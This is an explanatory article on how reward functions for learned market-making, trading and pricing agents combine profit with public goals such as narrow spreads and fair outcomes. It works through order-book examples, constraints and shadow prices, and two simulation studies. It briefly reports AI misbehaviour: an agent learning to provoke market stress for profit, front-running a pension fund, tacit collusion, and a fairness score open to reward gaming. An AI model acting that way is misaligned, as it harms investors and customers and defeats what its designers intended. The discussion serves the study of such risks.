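# Reward design for learned trading and pricing agents: balancing profit, price stability and public duties

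## What does a learned market agent maximise, and whom does it affect?

A learned market agent is a program that trades securities or sets prices, using either a policy learned from reward or the decisions of a language model given a goal. Most agents in the research literature are trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually favours the actions that earn higher numbers. The rule that produces the number is the reward function. Profit is the obvious reward for a market agent because a firm can measure it at every step and usually runs the agent to make a profit.

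Profit does not measure how an agent affects the people it trades with. Other people pay the prices it quotes, and they may be unable to sell when it stops quoting. Some designers therefore add public-interest terms to the reward, which measure effects on others such as the cost of trading, the size of price swings or customers' bills. Judging these attempts requires some knowledge of how markets form prices and how an agent learns from them.

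### The order book

Many exchanges match trades through a limit order book, a running list of offers to buy and to sell, each with a price and a size. An invented one, for a share worth about $100, might look like this:

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $100.06 | 500 |
| Sell | $100.03 | 300 |
| Sell | $100.02 | 200 |
| Buy | $99.98 | 200 |
| Buy | $99.97 | 300 |
| Buy | $99.94 | 500 |

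The spread is the gap between the best selling price and the best buying price, which is 4 cents. The half-spread is the distance from the $100.00 midpoint to either price, which is 2 cents. Anyone who wants to trade immediately pays roughly the half-spread to do so.

Suppose a pension fund wants 600 shares at once. It buys 200 at $100.02, 300 at $100.03 and 100 at $100.06, an average of about 3.2 cents above the midpoint. The cheapest remaining offer is then $100.06, so the midpoint has risen to $100.02 and the spread has doubled to 8 cents. The 2-cent rise in the midpoint is the fund's price impact, and whoever buys next pays for it too, at least until new sell orders arrive. If every size in the table were halved, the order would use up all the sell orders and still be 100 shares short. A thin book therefore tends to raise volatility, the size of price changes over a period, which analysts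 usually measure as a standard deviation.

### A market maker's day

A market maker is a trader that continually offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the difference between the two prices. Suppose the best buy order and the best sell order in the table, each for 200 shares, come from a learned market maker that revises its quotes every second.

At each step the agent receives a state, which is a description of its situation. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2024) lists what designers usually include in the state, such as recent prices, trading volume, the spread, volatility and the agent's inventory, the stock it holds or owes after unbalanced trades. The agent then takes an action by setting a price and a size for each of its two quotes. A second later it receives a new state and a reward, which in the simplest case is the change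 in its wealth. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and training changes that rule.

The agent starts the day with no inventory. Early on, a buyer takes 200 shares from it at $100.02 and a seller delivers 200 at $99.98. The agent is $8 richer and holds nothing. Later in the morning only sellers turn up. The agent buys 1,000 shares at $99.98 while the midpoint stays at $100.00, and then the midpoint drops to $99.90. It has now lost $80 on those shares, and the loss has two parts:

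change in wealth = (half-spread × shares traded) + (inventory × change in midpoint)

The agent earned $20 from the half-spread and lost $100 on the stock it was holding. Had the midpoint risen by 10 cents instead, the same purchases would have made $120. Bai and colleagues distinguish between earning the spread and speculating on inventory. Other traders benefit from an agent that stands ready to trade with them, but much less from its bets on the price. A reward equal to the change in wealth adds the two kinds of profit together, so an agent may learn to increase its reward through either one.

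With 1,000 shares in hand, the agent would do well to lower both of its quotes, because a cheaper offer attracts buyers and a lower bid puts off further sellers. Nobody has to program this. Over many practice days the training algorithm makes actions more likely if they tended to precede high totals. Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, give the standard objective, which is to find the policy that maximises

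E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

up to the last step. R₀, R₁ and so on are the successive rewards, E stands for the average over everything that chance might bring, and γ is the discount factor, normally a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99 and one step per second, a dollar one minute away counts for about 55 cents, and a dollar ten minutes away for about a quarter of a cent. The discount factor looks like a technical setting, but it also determines which consequences of a trade can influence the agent at all.

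### Position-takers, sellers and language models

Market makers are one of three kinds of agent in this field. Another is the trader that takes positions, either to hold a portfolio or to execute one large order at the lowest cost. Its reward is often the return on its holdings. Aldridge and colleagues describe a common variant that divides this return by current volatility, so a 1% gain counts for half as much when volatility has doubled. This encourages the agent to hold less in volatile markets.

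The remaining kind of agent is the seller that sets prices, such as a shop or an electricity retailer. It has no order book. It posts a price, customers buy or go elsewhere, and its reward is the margin per unit multiplied by the number of units sold.

Agents built on language models can do any of these jobs, but they get part of their objective from a written instruction. In the systems that Aldridge and colleagues survey, human managers set the overall portfolio objectives, and the agent plans and trades to meet them. One example, FINMEM, has a profile that sets the agent's risk tolerance and trading style, a layered memory for news and company reports, and a module that combines the two with current market conditions to reach a decision. The designer of a reward function has to choose a weight, the number that sets how much one term counts against another. An instruction to seek good returns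 without undue risk includes no such number, so the model makes the trade-off itself, case by case, influenced by its earlier general training.

### Costs that fall on others

The pricing agent is the simplest example of how a reward based only on profit leaves out harm to customers. Suppose a product costs the seller $8. At a price of $10, 100 people buy it and the seller makes $200. At $12, only 60 buy it and the seller makes $240. An agent that maximises profit therefore charges $12. Its reward rises by $40, while 60 customers each pay $2 more and 40 go without.

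In securities markets, if the market maker in the table doubles its half-spread and no rival undercuts it, anyone who wants to trade immediately must pay 2 cents more per share. If it stops quoting during a turbulent hour, it avoids losses, but people who have to sell in that hour receive worse prices. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, describes how an adaptive algorithm may detect that a pension fund is partway through a large purchase and buy ahead of it, so that the fund pays more. It also describes how algorithms may learn that a price cut only provokes matching cuts, and settle into wider spreads or higher prices without any agreement between their owners.

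Other harms arise only when many agents act alike. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms with similar models could take similar positions and then sell together under stress, partly because no single firm takes account of the combined effect. The committee also described a more troubling hypothetical scenario, in which an autonomous model learns that episodes of market stress increase its profits and acts to make them more likely.

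Pursuing profit sometimes benefits the public. AFM points out that market makers with better forecasts run less risk of trading against someone better informed, so they can quote narrower spreads and keep quoting in volatile markets. Competition then passes part of the gain on to other traders. But nothing in a profit-only reward stops the agent from switching to less helpful behaviour when that is more profitable. Bai and colleagues note that profit, market impact and regulators' requirements are hard to combine in a single reward function, and much of the research on reward design is about ways to combine them.

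### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash shows what can happen when an automated program's objective omits something important. The program at its centre followed a fixed rule, so the episode is not evidence about learned agents.

US markets were already nervous that afternoon because of bad economic news from Europe. A large investor wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth over $4 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor's algorithm fed in orders at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The same investor had earlier combined manual trading with algorithms that took price and time into account, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes. Volume was a poor guide to how much the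 market could absorb, because fast traders who bought the contracts quickly sold them on to one another. Their trades raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

Duffy (2010), in Senate testimony for the exchange operator CME, reported that at the worst moment, several traders' sales of just 1,100 contracts pushed the price down by 12.75 index points in about half a second. The spread, which had been 0.25 points for most of that hour, widened to 6.5 points for less than a millisecond.

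The disruption spread to individual shares. CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official staff report, covers almost 8,000 shares and exchange-traded funds, many of which fell by 5% to 15% before recovering. Some trades went through at a penny and others at $100,000. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* explains that the other side of those trades was often a "stub quote", an order at an absurd price that a market maker did not expect to trade but had entered to meet its quoting obligation, the duty to keep offering prices. The exchanges and Finra, the brokers' self-regulatory body, cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60% away from those at 2.40 p.m. Many other trades at badly depressed prices stood, and the sellers bore the loss.

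Chilton (2010), then a commissioner of the futures regulator, said in his statement *Crash Cart* that no single party was to blame for the crash and that buyers were already scarce before the large sale. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on earlier days. If so, strategies that had looked harmless in ordinary conditions did little to steady the market during the crash.

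### How far learned agents are in use

Machine learning is widespread in algorithmic trading, but fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not, according to the AFM. The Bank of England had found much the same a year earlier. Trading firms and hedge funds used models to predict prices, mostly within rule-based systems and with a person involved, while they experimented with neural networks that could run a strategy with little human help. Scarce data on unusual market conditions held those experiments back, as did the risk of large positions that nobody at the firm could explain.

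In ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), a survey by the EU's markets regulator, 728 firms reported 836 uses of AI, including projects still in development. Ten were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading, and firms classed 5% of all uses as highly autonomous. These figures may understate AI use and autonomy among specialist traders, because a third of the respondents had ten staff or fewer and only eight were based in the Netherlands, home to several of Europe's largest market-making firms. The survey did not cover retail pricing.

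The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) says that risks are likely to increase, potentially rapidly, as firms plan to deploy more advanced AI. In April the Bank said it was running simulations of AI risks, including herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). By the end of June its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, had said that existing rules were not designed for autonomous agents, according to Seers's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*.

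Research on how different rewards affect a market relies mostly on simulation. Bai and colleagues sort the studies in their survey by whether they use a real market, replayed historical data or an artificial market, and most use one of the last two. In one exception, an agent executed large orders in a real market for five days.

Replayed data is poorly suited to studying public-interest terms because the recorded prices stay the same whatever the agent does, and only its own cash and inventory change. This is a reasonable approximation for a small investor, and it gives a fair estimate of the agent's profit. However, it cannot show whether the agent made prices more volatile or trading more expensive for others. Measuring those effects requires either a live market or a simulated one in which other traders respond, and the results of a simulation depend on how researchers programmed those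 traders.

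## How can profit and public goals be combined in one objective?

A reward is a single number, so a designer who wants both profit and narrow spreads must either combine them in that number or limit the spread and let the agent maximise profit within the limit. Research on learning with several objectives shows when these approaches lead to the same behaviour and when they differ. A market maker that makes only one decision can illustrate most of the differences.

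### A market maker with one decision

Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2023), in *Robust Market Making*, use a standard model in which orders become rarer as the market maker's quote moves away from the midpoint. If the half-spread is d, orders on one side of the market arrive at the rate

A·exp(−k·d)

A is the rate at which orders would arrive at a half-spread of zero, and k determines how quickly that rate falls as the quote widens. In the basic version of the model, A is 140, k is 1.5 and the asset's price starts at 100. If prices are in dollars, time is in hours and each order is for one share, the agent earns the half-spread, d dollars, on every order, so its hourly profit on that side is A·d·exp(−k·d) dollars.

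A wider quote earns more on each order but attracts fewer orders. Profit peaks at a half-spread of d = 1/k, or $0.667, where about 51 orders an hour bring in $34.3. These numbers come from a model that ignores inventory and price changes, not from a real market. Suppose the designer wants a half-spread of $0.50.

### Weighted sums

The most common method is to add the objectives together, each multiplied by a weight:

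reward = profit + w × public-interest term

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines a weight in a weighted sum as the amount that one unit of an objective contributes to the total. In its example of a mine that produces several minerals, the weights are the market prices per kilo. Standard training algorithms work unchanged with a weighted sum, because applying the weights to a day's total rewards gives the same result as weighting each reward and then adding them up.

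For the market maker, the public-interest term is −d, and the agent maximises A·d·exp(−k·d) − w·d. It widens its quote until the extra profit from widening further no longer exceeds the extra penalty, which happens when

A·exp(−k·d)·(1 − k·d) = w

With w = 16.5, the best half-spread is $0.50. Hourly profit falls by about 3.7% to $33.1, while the number of orders rises by 28%. The loss is small because the profit curve is almost flat near its peak.

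Lowering the quote further costs more profit. Doubling the weight to 33 lowers the quote only to $0.386 and leaves profit about 12% below its peak. At a weight of 140 or more, the best half-spread is zero and the agent earns no profit. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) warn that outcomes rarely change in proportion to weights, so a designer who tunes them by hand is making educated guesses. They also object that this leaves engineers to decide trade-offs that someone else, such as a government, should decide.

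### A weight is the price of a constraint

A constraint is a limit the agent must respect whatever profit it gives up. Here the agent would maximise profit subject to d ≤ 0.50. The usual way to solve such a problem is to attach a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, to any excess over the limit:

A·d·exp(−k·d) − λ·(d − 0.50)

The term λ·0.50 is the same for every quote, so it does not affect which quote is best. The rest is the weighted sum from before, with λ in place of w. A multiplier of λ = 16.5 brings the agent exactly to the limit.

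This number is also known as the constraint's shadow price, because it measures what the limit costs at the margin. Raising the cap by one cent to $0.51 would add about 16 cents to hourly profit. In this market, choosing a weight of 16.5 is therefore the same as choosing a cap of $0.50. Anyone who sets a weight also sets a limit, perhaps without knowing what it is. *Profit equitably* (Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and Balch, 2021) rewards a simulated market maker for profit plus a measure of how similarly ordinary investors fare. It describes the weight on that measure both as dollars per unit of equality and as a relaxed constraint.

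The same relationship holds for agents that make long sequences of decisions. A constrained Markov decision process, the standard formal model, asks for the policy that maximises

E[total reward], subject to E[total cost] ≤ q

where the cost might be the sum of half-spreads over a day and q is the limit. As Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Altman showed in 1999 that this becomes a linear program if one solves for the share of time spent on each action in each state, instead of for the policy itself. Computers can solve small problems of this type exactly, and the solution includes a shadow price for every constraint.

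A learning agent usually has to find the multiplier by trial and error. After each round of training, the algorithm applies the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − limit))

where η is a step size. Take η = 50 and start the market maker at λ = 0. It quotes $0.667, which is $0.167 over the limit, so λ rises to 8.3. The next quotes are $0.573, $0.539 and $0.522, and λ approaches 16.5 as the quote approaches $0.50.

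Rawat tested this rule on a simulated factory with a carbon budget. The exact shadow price was 1.20 per ton, and the learned multiplier settled at 1.40. The factory stayed within its budget but earned 178, compared with 186 for the exact solution. An agent trained on profit alone earned 258 and emitted more than three times the budget.

### When the market changes

A weight and a cap that agree in one market can disagree in the next. This table gives the best half-spread when orders arrive at half or double the original rate and the designer leaves everything else alone:

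| Objective | A = 70 | A = 140 | A = 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | $0.667 | $0.667 | $0.667 |
| Profit minus 16.5·d per hour | $0.386 | $0.50 | $0.574 |
| Profit minus 16.5 per hour for each dollar above $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.574 |
| Profit with a cap at $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |

Doubling A doubles the profit from every quote but leaves the penalty unchanged, so the penalty has half as much influence. The shadow price of the cap also rises, to 33.1. In the quiet market the shadow price is only 8.3, and the fixed weight pushes the quote well below what the designer wanted. The cap is $0.50 in all of these markets.

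The penalty in the third row applies only to the excess over the limit. It has exactly the same effect as the cap when its weight is above the shadow price, so a weight of 40 would hold the quote at $0.50 in all three markets.

Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, found the same pattern in simulated heating control, where rooms had to stay within a comfortable temperature range. The weight that performed best on the 30 training scenarios did 3.9% worse on 48 unseen buildings than a hard constraint, because the shadow price varied with building and climate. A weight ten times as large matched the hard constraint on both sets.

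Those results come from a controller that plans with a model of the building. When Chen and colleagues instead trained agents by reinforcement learning, the agents did not learn the requirement from a fixed penalty. An adjustable multiplier worked best after long training.

A weight can still be the better choice, because violating a requirement makes sense when meeting it costs more than it is worth. When Chen and colleagues rescored their runs with a much lower value on comfort, a well-chosen penalty beat the hard constraint by up to 28%. Designers can use a fixed weight if they know how much a narrower spread is worth, or a constraint if they know only what spread is acceptable.

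### Charging by the hour or by the trade

Since people pay the spread only when they trade, it might seem more natural to charge the penalty on each trade. Suppose the designer deducts c·d per trade, where c is a proportion below one. The agent's hourly reward becomes

A·exp(−k·d)·(d − c·d) = (1 − c)·A·d·exp(−k·d)

This is the original profit multiplied by a constant. The constant lowers the profit curve without moving its peak, so the best quote returns to $0.667. Even with c at 0.9, the agent keeps a tenth of its profit and quotes as it would with no penalty. The penalty works like a flat-rate tax on profit, taking the same share from every quote.

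Unlike the per-trade penalties, the hourly penalty applies whether or not anybody trades, so a wider quote always makes it larger. The total of the per-trade penalties grows only up to $0.667 and then shrinks, because it leaves out everyone who stops trading when the quote is wide.

A flat charge per trade is worse still, because it widens the quote by the amount of the charge. A flat bonus of b per trade narrows the best quote to 1/k − b. With b at $0.167, the agent quotes $0.50 whatever the value of A, since profit and bonus both grow with the number of orders. But the quote still depends on k. Wang and colleagues let k fall as low as 1.125, which would raise the quote to $0.722.

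### Outcomes that no weight can reach

The Pareto front is the set of outcomes in which no objective can be improved without worsening another. In the basic example, every half-spread from zero to $0.667 is on the front, and anything wider is worse for both the agent and its customers. Each further cent of narrowing reduces profit by more than the last, so the front is concave, meaning that a graph of profit against narrowness bulges outwards. Every point on a concave front is the best choice for some weight.

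If quoting below $0.60 requires a faster data feed that costs $2 an hour, the front has a dent. As the weight rises from zero to 5.7, the quote falls from $0.667 to $0.60. It stays there until the weight reaches about 26.9, then drops straight to $0.425. No weight produces a quote of $0.50, although a cap does, with an hourly profit of $31.1. Maximising a weighted sum amounts to moving a straight line inwards until it touches the front, so it cannot select points inside the dent.

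Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with some of both. The owner prefers the mixed site because it partly satisfies two groups of clients, but if its deposits are small enough, no set of weights on the two minerals will select it.

Randomizing or alternating between policies can fill the dent in the front. An agent that quotes $0.425 57% of the time and $0.60 the rest of the time has an average half-spread of $0.50. If it pays for the data feed only while using it, it earns $31.5, slightly more than under the cap. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that weighted sums reach the whole front when such mixtures are allowed, but can miss parts of it if the agent must always act the same way in the same state.

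Whether a mixture is acceptable depends on who bears the result. Hayes and colleagues compare a commuter whose employer cares only about usual punctuality with one who pays a fine for every late arrival. The mixed market maker meets a limit on its average half-spread but breaks a cap on each quote 43% of the time. A Lagrange multiplier normally enforces only the average limit, a weakness that *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) also identifies.

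Fixed weights also give the agent no reason to mix two quotes in a particular proportion. At the weight where the quote jumps, $0.425 and $0.60 earn the same reward, so the agent has no reason to divide its time 57 to 43 between them. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this problem arises even in a simple task. An agent moves among three places and must spend at least a third of its time in each of two, and otherwise as much as possible in the third. If one of the two required places has a higher weight, the agent never visits the other. With equal weights, it can meet both requirements only if all three places are worth the same, but then every route scores equally well, including staying in one place forever.

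This is consistent with *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), which proves that weighted and constrained problems trace the same Pareto front, although the two results seem to conflict. The right weight gives the best achievable total, but several policies may share that total and only some of them satisfy the constraint.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem by continuing to update the multiplier after training, while the agent is in use. In the market maker's case, λ would rise above 26.9 while the quote was $0.60 and fall back while it was $0.425, and the agent would alternate between the two quotes in the right proportions. If the designer freezes λ after training, it becomes an ordinary fixed weight, with all the drift shown in the table.

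### Targets and strict priorities

A designer can also set a target outcome and train the agent to get close to it. Tchebycheff scalarisation does this by taking the ideal value of each objective and minimising the largest weighted shortfall. For the market maker with the data feed, the ideals are a profit of $34.3 and a half-spread of zero. If a dollar of half-spread counts as much as $6.54 of profit, the best half-spread is $0.50, since a wider quote increases the shortfall on spread and a narrower one increases the shortfall on profit. Qiu and colleagues prove that this method can reach every point on the front, including those in its dents. Training is harder, however, because the largest shortfall over a day is not the sum of the shortfalls at each step, so standard algorithms do not apply directly.

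Strict priority ranks the objectives and uses a lower one only to choose among policies that are equally good on all those above it. If a narrow spread comes first, the agent goes to the extreme of quoting a half-spread of zero, because even the smallest narrowing outranks any amount of profit. Hayes and colleagues describe a softer form with slack, which lets the agent give up a set amount of the first objective to gain on the next.

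Suppose the agent puts profit first, with slack of 3.7%, and the narrowest spread second. It then quotes $0.50 at every value of A in the table, because the slack is a percentage of profit and so scales with the size of the market.

A hard constraint is a kind of priority. Roijers and colleagues rank any policy that breaks a constraint, however profitable, below every policy that respects it. This ranking leaves open what to do when no action satisfies the constraint. In such cases, Chen and colleagues had their controller minimise the violation first and the cost second, which amounts to giving the violation infinite weight.

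### Units, scaling and delayed measures

The value of a weight depends on its units. The figure of 16.5 applies to half-spreads in dollars and penalties per hour. If the program records half-spreads in cents, the equivalent weight is 0.165. The weight also depends on the time step. If the agent acts 200 times an hour, a penalty of 16.5·d per hour is 0.0825·d per step. A designer who deducts 16.5·d at every step by mistake has set an hourly weight of 3,300, and the agent would quote a half-spread of zero.

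The training algorithm may also rescale rewards in ways that override the chosen weights. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a simulated task that penalized agents for touching lava. When the researchers added the penalty to the other rewards before the algorithm compared attempts, even a weight of 0.01 cut contact with lava almost to its minimum. A likely reason is that algorithms of this kind compare each attempt with others in the same batch and stretch small differences to a standard size. When a second penalty was also active, the trade-off was more gradual if the algorithm compared attempts on each term separately before applying the weights.

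Some public goals can be measured only after a delay. Dwarakanath and colleagues wanted to reward their market maker when ordinary investors, who each traded once a day at random times, got similar results. Equality can't be measured from a single trade, so the researchers recalculated an equality index at regular intervals and rewarded the agent with the change since the last calculation. If the index stood at 0.40, then 0.55, then 0.50 at the close, the rewards would be 0.40, 0.15 and −0.05, which add up to the final 0.50. Using the level of the index as the reward each time would give a total of 1.45 and count the early trades three times.

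The rewards add up to the day's result only if the discount factor is 1, as it was in that study. With a factor of 0.99 per second, a fairness reward given at the close would have almost no influence on the morning's quotes, whatever weight the designer gave it.

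## What happens when a market maker is also rewarded for narrow spreads or fair outcomes?

Two experiments, published twenty years apart, added a public-interest term to the reward of a market maker that learned to quote continuously. One penalised wide spreads, and the other rewarded similar results among small traders. Both used only simulated markets.

### A market with informed and uninformed traders

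In *An Electronic Market-Maker*, Chan and Shelton (2001) simulated a market with one stock, one market maker and two kinds of customer. The stock has a true value that the market maker cannot see. Exactly one thing happens at each step: the true value jumps up or down by one unit, an informed trader arrives, or an uninformed trader arrives. Informed traders know the true value. They buy one share if it is worth more than the asking price, sell one if it is worth less than the bid, and otherwise leave. Uninformed traders buy or sell one share at random, whatever the price.

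Suppose the true value is 100 and the agent bids 99 and asks 101. An uninformed buyer pays 101, and the agent earns 1. If the value has risen to 103 before the agent adjusts its quotes, an informed trader buys at 101 and the agent loses 2, which cancels the profit from two uninformed trades. A wider spread helps the agent in both cases because uninformed traders pay more and informed traders have fewer chances to trade at a profit.

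The agent observes its own spread, which can be one to four units, and the order imbalance, which is buy orders minus sell orders since it last changed its quotes. A positive imbalance suggests that the quotes are too low. At each step the agent can raise or lower its bid and its ask by one unit, or leave either unchanged.

The general form of the reward has three weights:

reward = w₁ × change in profit + w₂ × change in inventory + w₃ × market quality

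Market quality could mean the spread, the depth of the book or the smoothness of prices from one trade to the next. The experiments used the spread and left the inventory term out of the reward. As written, that term would not have controlled risk, because the changes in inventory add up to the final inventory, which is negative when the agent owes shares. A weight that discouraged holding 100 shares would therefore encourage owing 100. The program valued each trade at the true price, partly because an agent that valued its stock at its own quotes could make a paper profit by moving those quotes.

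In a simpler version, the agent bought and sold at a single price. It was bound to lose money, and only had to learn how large an order imbalance to wait for before changing the price. The best threshold was one order when uninformed trading was light, two when it was moderate and three when it was heavy. Agents rewarded after every trade usually learned the best threshold when it was one or two, but when it was three, about 80% of them settled on two. In those conditions, agents that learned only from the day's total profit, using a different algorithm, chose three more often than any other threshold. Trained behaviour therefore depended on the algorithm as well as the reward, even in this small market.

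### Raising the weight on the spread

In the main experiment the reward was, in effect,

reward = profit − w × spread

at every step. The printed formula has a plus sign before the spread, but spreads fell as the weight rose, so the program must have treated the term as a penalty. Like the hourly penalty in the earlier example, it applied whether or not anybody traded.

Chan and Shelton ran 1,000 learning sessions at each of ten levels of uninformed trading, with each session lasting 1,000 simulated days of 250 steps. As the reward's weight on narrow spreads rose from 0 to 0.3, the average spread fell from nearly 3 units to about 1.5. A typical agent trained with a weight of 0.1 had an average spread of about 2.7 units. It tended to widen a spread of 1 and narrow a spread of 3 or 4. At all but the widest spread, it raised its quotes after a surplus of buyers.

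The weight therefore controlled the spread, but the market maker needed a spread of between 2.8 and 2.9 to break even, so it lost money over most of the range. Its profit covered only the narrowing from nearly 3 to about 2.8. A simulated agent can keep losing money indefinitely, whereas a firm would stop quoting or ask somebody to cover the loss.

In the one-decision example, the first few cents of narrowing cost almost nothing because a lower price attracted more orders. Here, uninformed traders would trade at any price, so narrowing the spread attracted no more of them, and every reduction in the spread lowered profit. This assumption probably exaggerates the cost of narrow spreads. It also leaves out one of their main benefits, which is that more people find it worthwhile to trade. The spread at a weight of zero does not show what a monopolist would charge, because the model capped spreads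 at 4.

### Aiming for zero profit

Chan and Shelton also tried a reward with no spread term:

reward = −|profit on this step − target|

With a target of zero, the average spread settled at 2.83, close to the break-even level from the first experiment. Daily profit averaged −0.48 but varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 19.

With a profit target, the designer doesn't have to guess which weight keeps the firm solvent. However, this formula penalises the size of each gain or loss, which doesn't quite match the goal of breaking even. An agent that gained 1 on half its trades and lost 1 on the others would break even over the day but be penalised on every trade. In this market, the formula happened to produce roughly zero average profit. A penalty on the day's total would match the goal better, but the agent would then have to work out which of 250 steps had caused it.

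Competition can also narrow spreads without a special reward. In *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making* (2026), the market maker with the best quote takes the order, and those who tie share it equally. Rivals can then undercut anyone earning a profit with a slightly better price, which leads to zero-profit quotes. A spread term matters more where a market maker faces few rivals, as in the 2001 simulation, where it faced none.

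### Random and fixed choices

The agents in the main experiment used stochastic policies, which give each action a probability. Chan and Shelton repeated the weight sweep with an algorithm that learns deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. The average spread again fell as the weight rose, but it varied much more at any given weight.

Quotes in this market move in whole units, so only an agent that mixes spreads, like the market maker with the data feed, can average a spread of 1.5. Random choices also help when the agent cannot see everything that matters. The same imbalance may occur when the quotes are too low and when they are correct, so a fixed response will sometimes be wrong. However, the two sets of agents also used different learning algorithms, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of randomness.

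When an agent varies its spread, customers pay more or less depending on when they arrive. The spread penalty does not measure this difference, so a designer who wants similar results for everyone needs to add another term to the reward.

### Rewarding similar results for small traders

*Profit equitably*, a 2021 study by Dwarakanath and colleagues, tested a reward term based on changes in an equality index. It used ABIDES, which simulates an exchange with an order book and many traders. Some traders buy when the price is below their own estimate of the share's value, and others follow price trends. Small traders each place one order a day, choosing at random its size and whether to buy or sell.

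The market maker chooses a half-spread and a depth. The depth sets how far beyond its best quotes it places orders. With the share at $100, a half-spread of 2 cents and a depth of 3 cents, it would offer shares at $100.02, $100.03, $100.04 and $100.05, and bid at each cent from $99.98 down to $99.95.

To measure equality, the researchers sorted the small traders' returns into 12 bins, each covering a range of returns. If pⱼ is the share of traders in bin j, the score is

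equality = 1 − H / ln 12, where H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

H is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how spread out it is across the bins. It is zero when all the traders are in one bin, which gives a score of 1. It reaches its maximum, ln 12, when each bin holds a twelfth of them, which gives a score of 0. The agent's reward was then

reward = profit + w × change in equality

The researchers first varied the market maker's settings themselves, without training an agent. Adding a market maker made small traders' results more equal, but the settings that earned the market maker more profit tended to make those results less equal. The researchers then trained agents with different weights on equality in the reward. Higher weights produced narrower spreads, deeper quotes and less dispersed returns. Some of the trained agents narrowed spreads and lowered volatility at a similar level of profit,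 although the reward had no term for spreads or volatility.

A likely explanation is that price impact in a thin book makes a small trader's result depend heavily on luck, and deep quotes close to the midpoint reduce that impact. In this simulation, lowering trading costs for everyone was apparently the easiest way to make traders' results similar.

### Equal losses earn a perfect score

The score does not require trading to be cheap. It depends only on how many traders are in each bin, and takes no account of whether the bins contain gains or losses. This table applies the formula to some invented cases in which different returns fall into different bins:

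| Small traders' returns | Equality score | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| All lose 1% | 1.00 | −1.0% |
| A tenth break even, the rest lose 1% | 0.87 | −0.9% |
| Half gain 1%, half break even | 0.72 | +0.5% |
| Half gain 1%, half lose 1% | 0.72 | 0% |
| Half gain 5%, half lose 5% | 0.72 | 0% |

Every trader in the third row does better than any trader in the first, but the first row has the higher equality score. If the weight were $10,000 per unit of equality, an agent that moved the market from the third row to the first would gain about $2,800 in reward, before counting any trading profit from the customers' losses. Preventing losses for a tenth of the traders, as in the second row, would reduce its reward.

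The last two rows have the same score because entropy ignores the distance between bins, so a gap of ten percentage points counts the same as a gap of two. The score also depends on where the bin edges fall. Two almost identical returns count as different if an edge separates them, while the score ignores larger differences within a bin.

There is no sign that the trained agents exploited these faults in the measure. But if a market maker charged every small trader an extra 2 cents a share, all their returns would fall by about the same amount and the score might not change. The narrower spreads in the experiment are therefore a result of how that market worked, and in another market, traders could have equal returns and still pay high trading costs. A different inequality index would not necessarily help. *Equitable Marketplace Mechanism Design* (Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and Balch, 2022),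 a study of exchange fees, uses one that also gives its best score to equal outcomes, however large or small.

The level of cost is a concern in retail markets because a market could treat every small investor identically and still charge all of them more than necessary. In a Bundesbank paper based on regulatory data, Hoffmann and Jank (2024) found that market makers serving small investors in Germany were extremely profitable. Their average Sharpe ratio, which compares returns with their volatility, was 17.85 before costs, more than twice the figure for trading firms active on the public order books. Hoffmann and Jank estimate that the market makers could give up around 60% of their revenue in exchange for access to these customers' orders.

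### Adding a measure of average cost

The obvious remedy is to measure what small traders pay as well as how similarly they fare:

reward = profit + w₁ × change in equality − w₂ × average cost

Cost can be measured by comparing each trade's price with the midpoint at the time. If the midpoint is $100.00, someone who buys at $100.03 or sells at $99.97 has paid 3 cents. The effective spread is twice this amount. Average return would be a poor measure of cost because it includes price changes after the trade, which are mostly luck.

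If every customer pays 4 cents, the equality score is perfect and the average cost is 4 cents. If half pay 1 cent and half pay 2, the score may be lower, but the average cost is only 1.5 cents. A reward based only on equality always favours the first market. If the reward also includes average cost, the designer has to decide how much inequality to accept for an average saving of 2.5 cents.

US firms have to calculate a measure of this kind anyway. The SEC, the US securities regulator, amended its rules on reporting how well firms execute customers' orders, and later set a compliance date of 1 August 2026. Firms must publish a summary that includes the average effective spread, both as an amount and as a percentage of the quoted spread. According to Katten's *the effective spread of order execution quality reporting*, a law firm's guide to the changes, the summary breaks the figures down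 by order size, so a designer could check whether small and large orders receive similar treatment.

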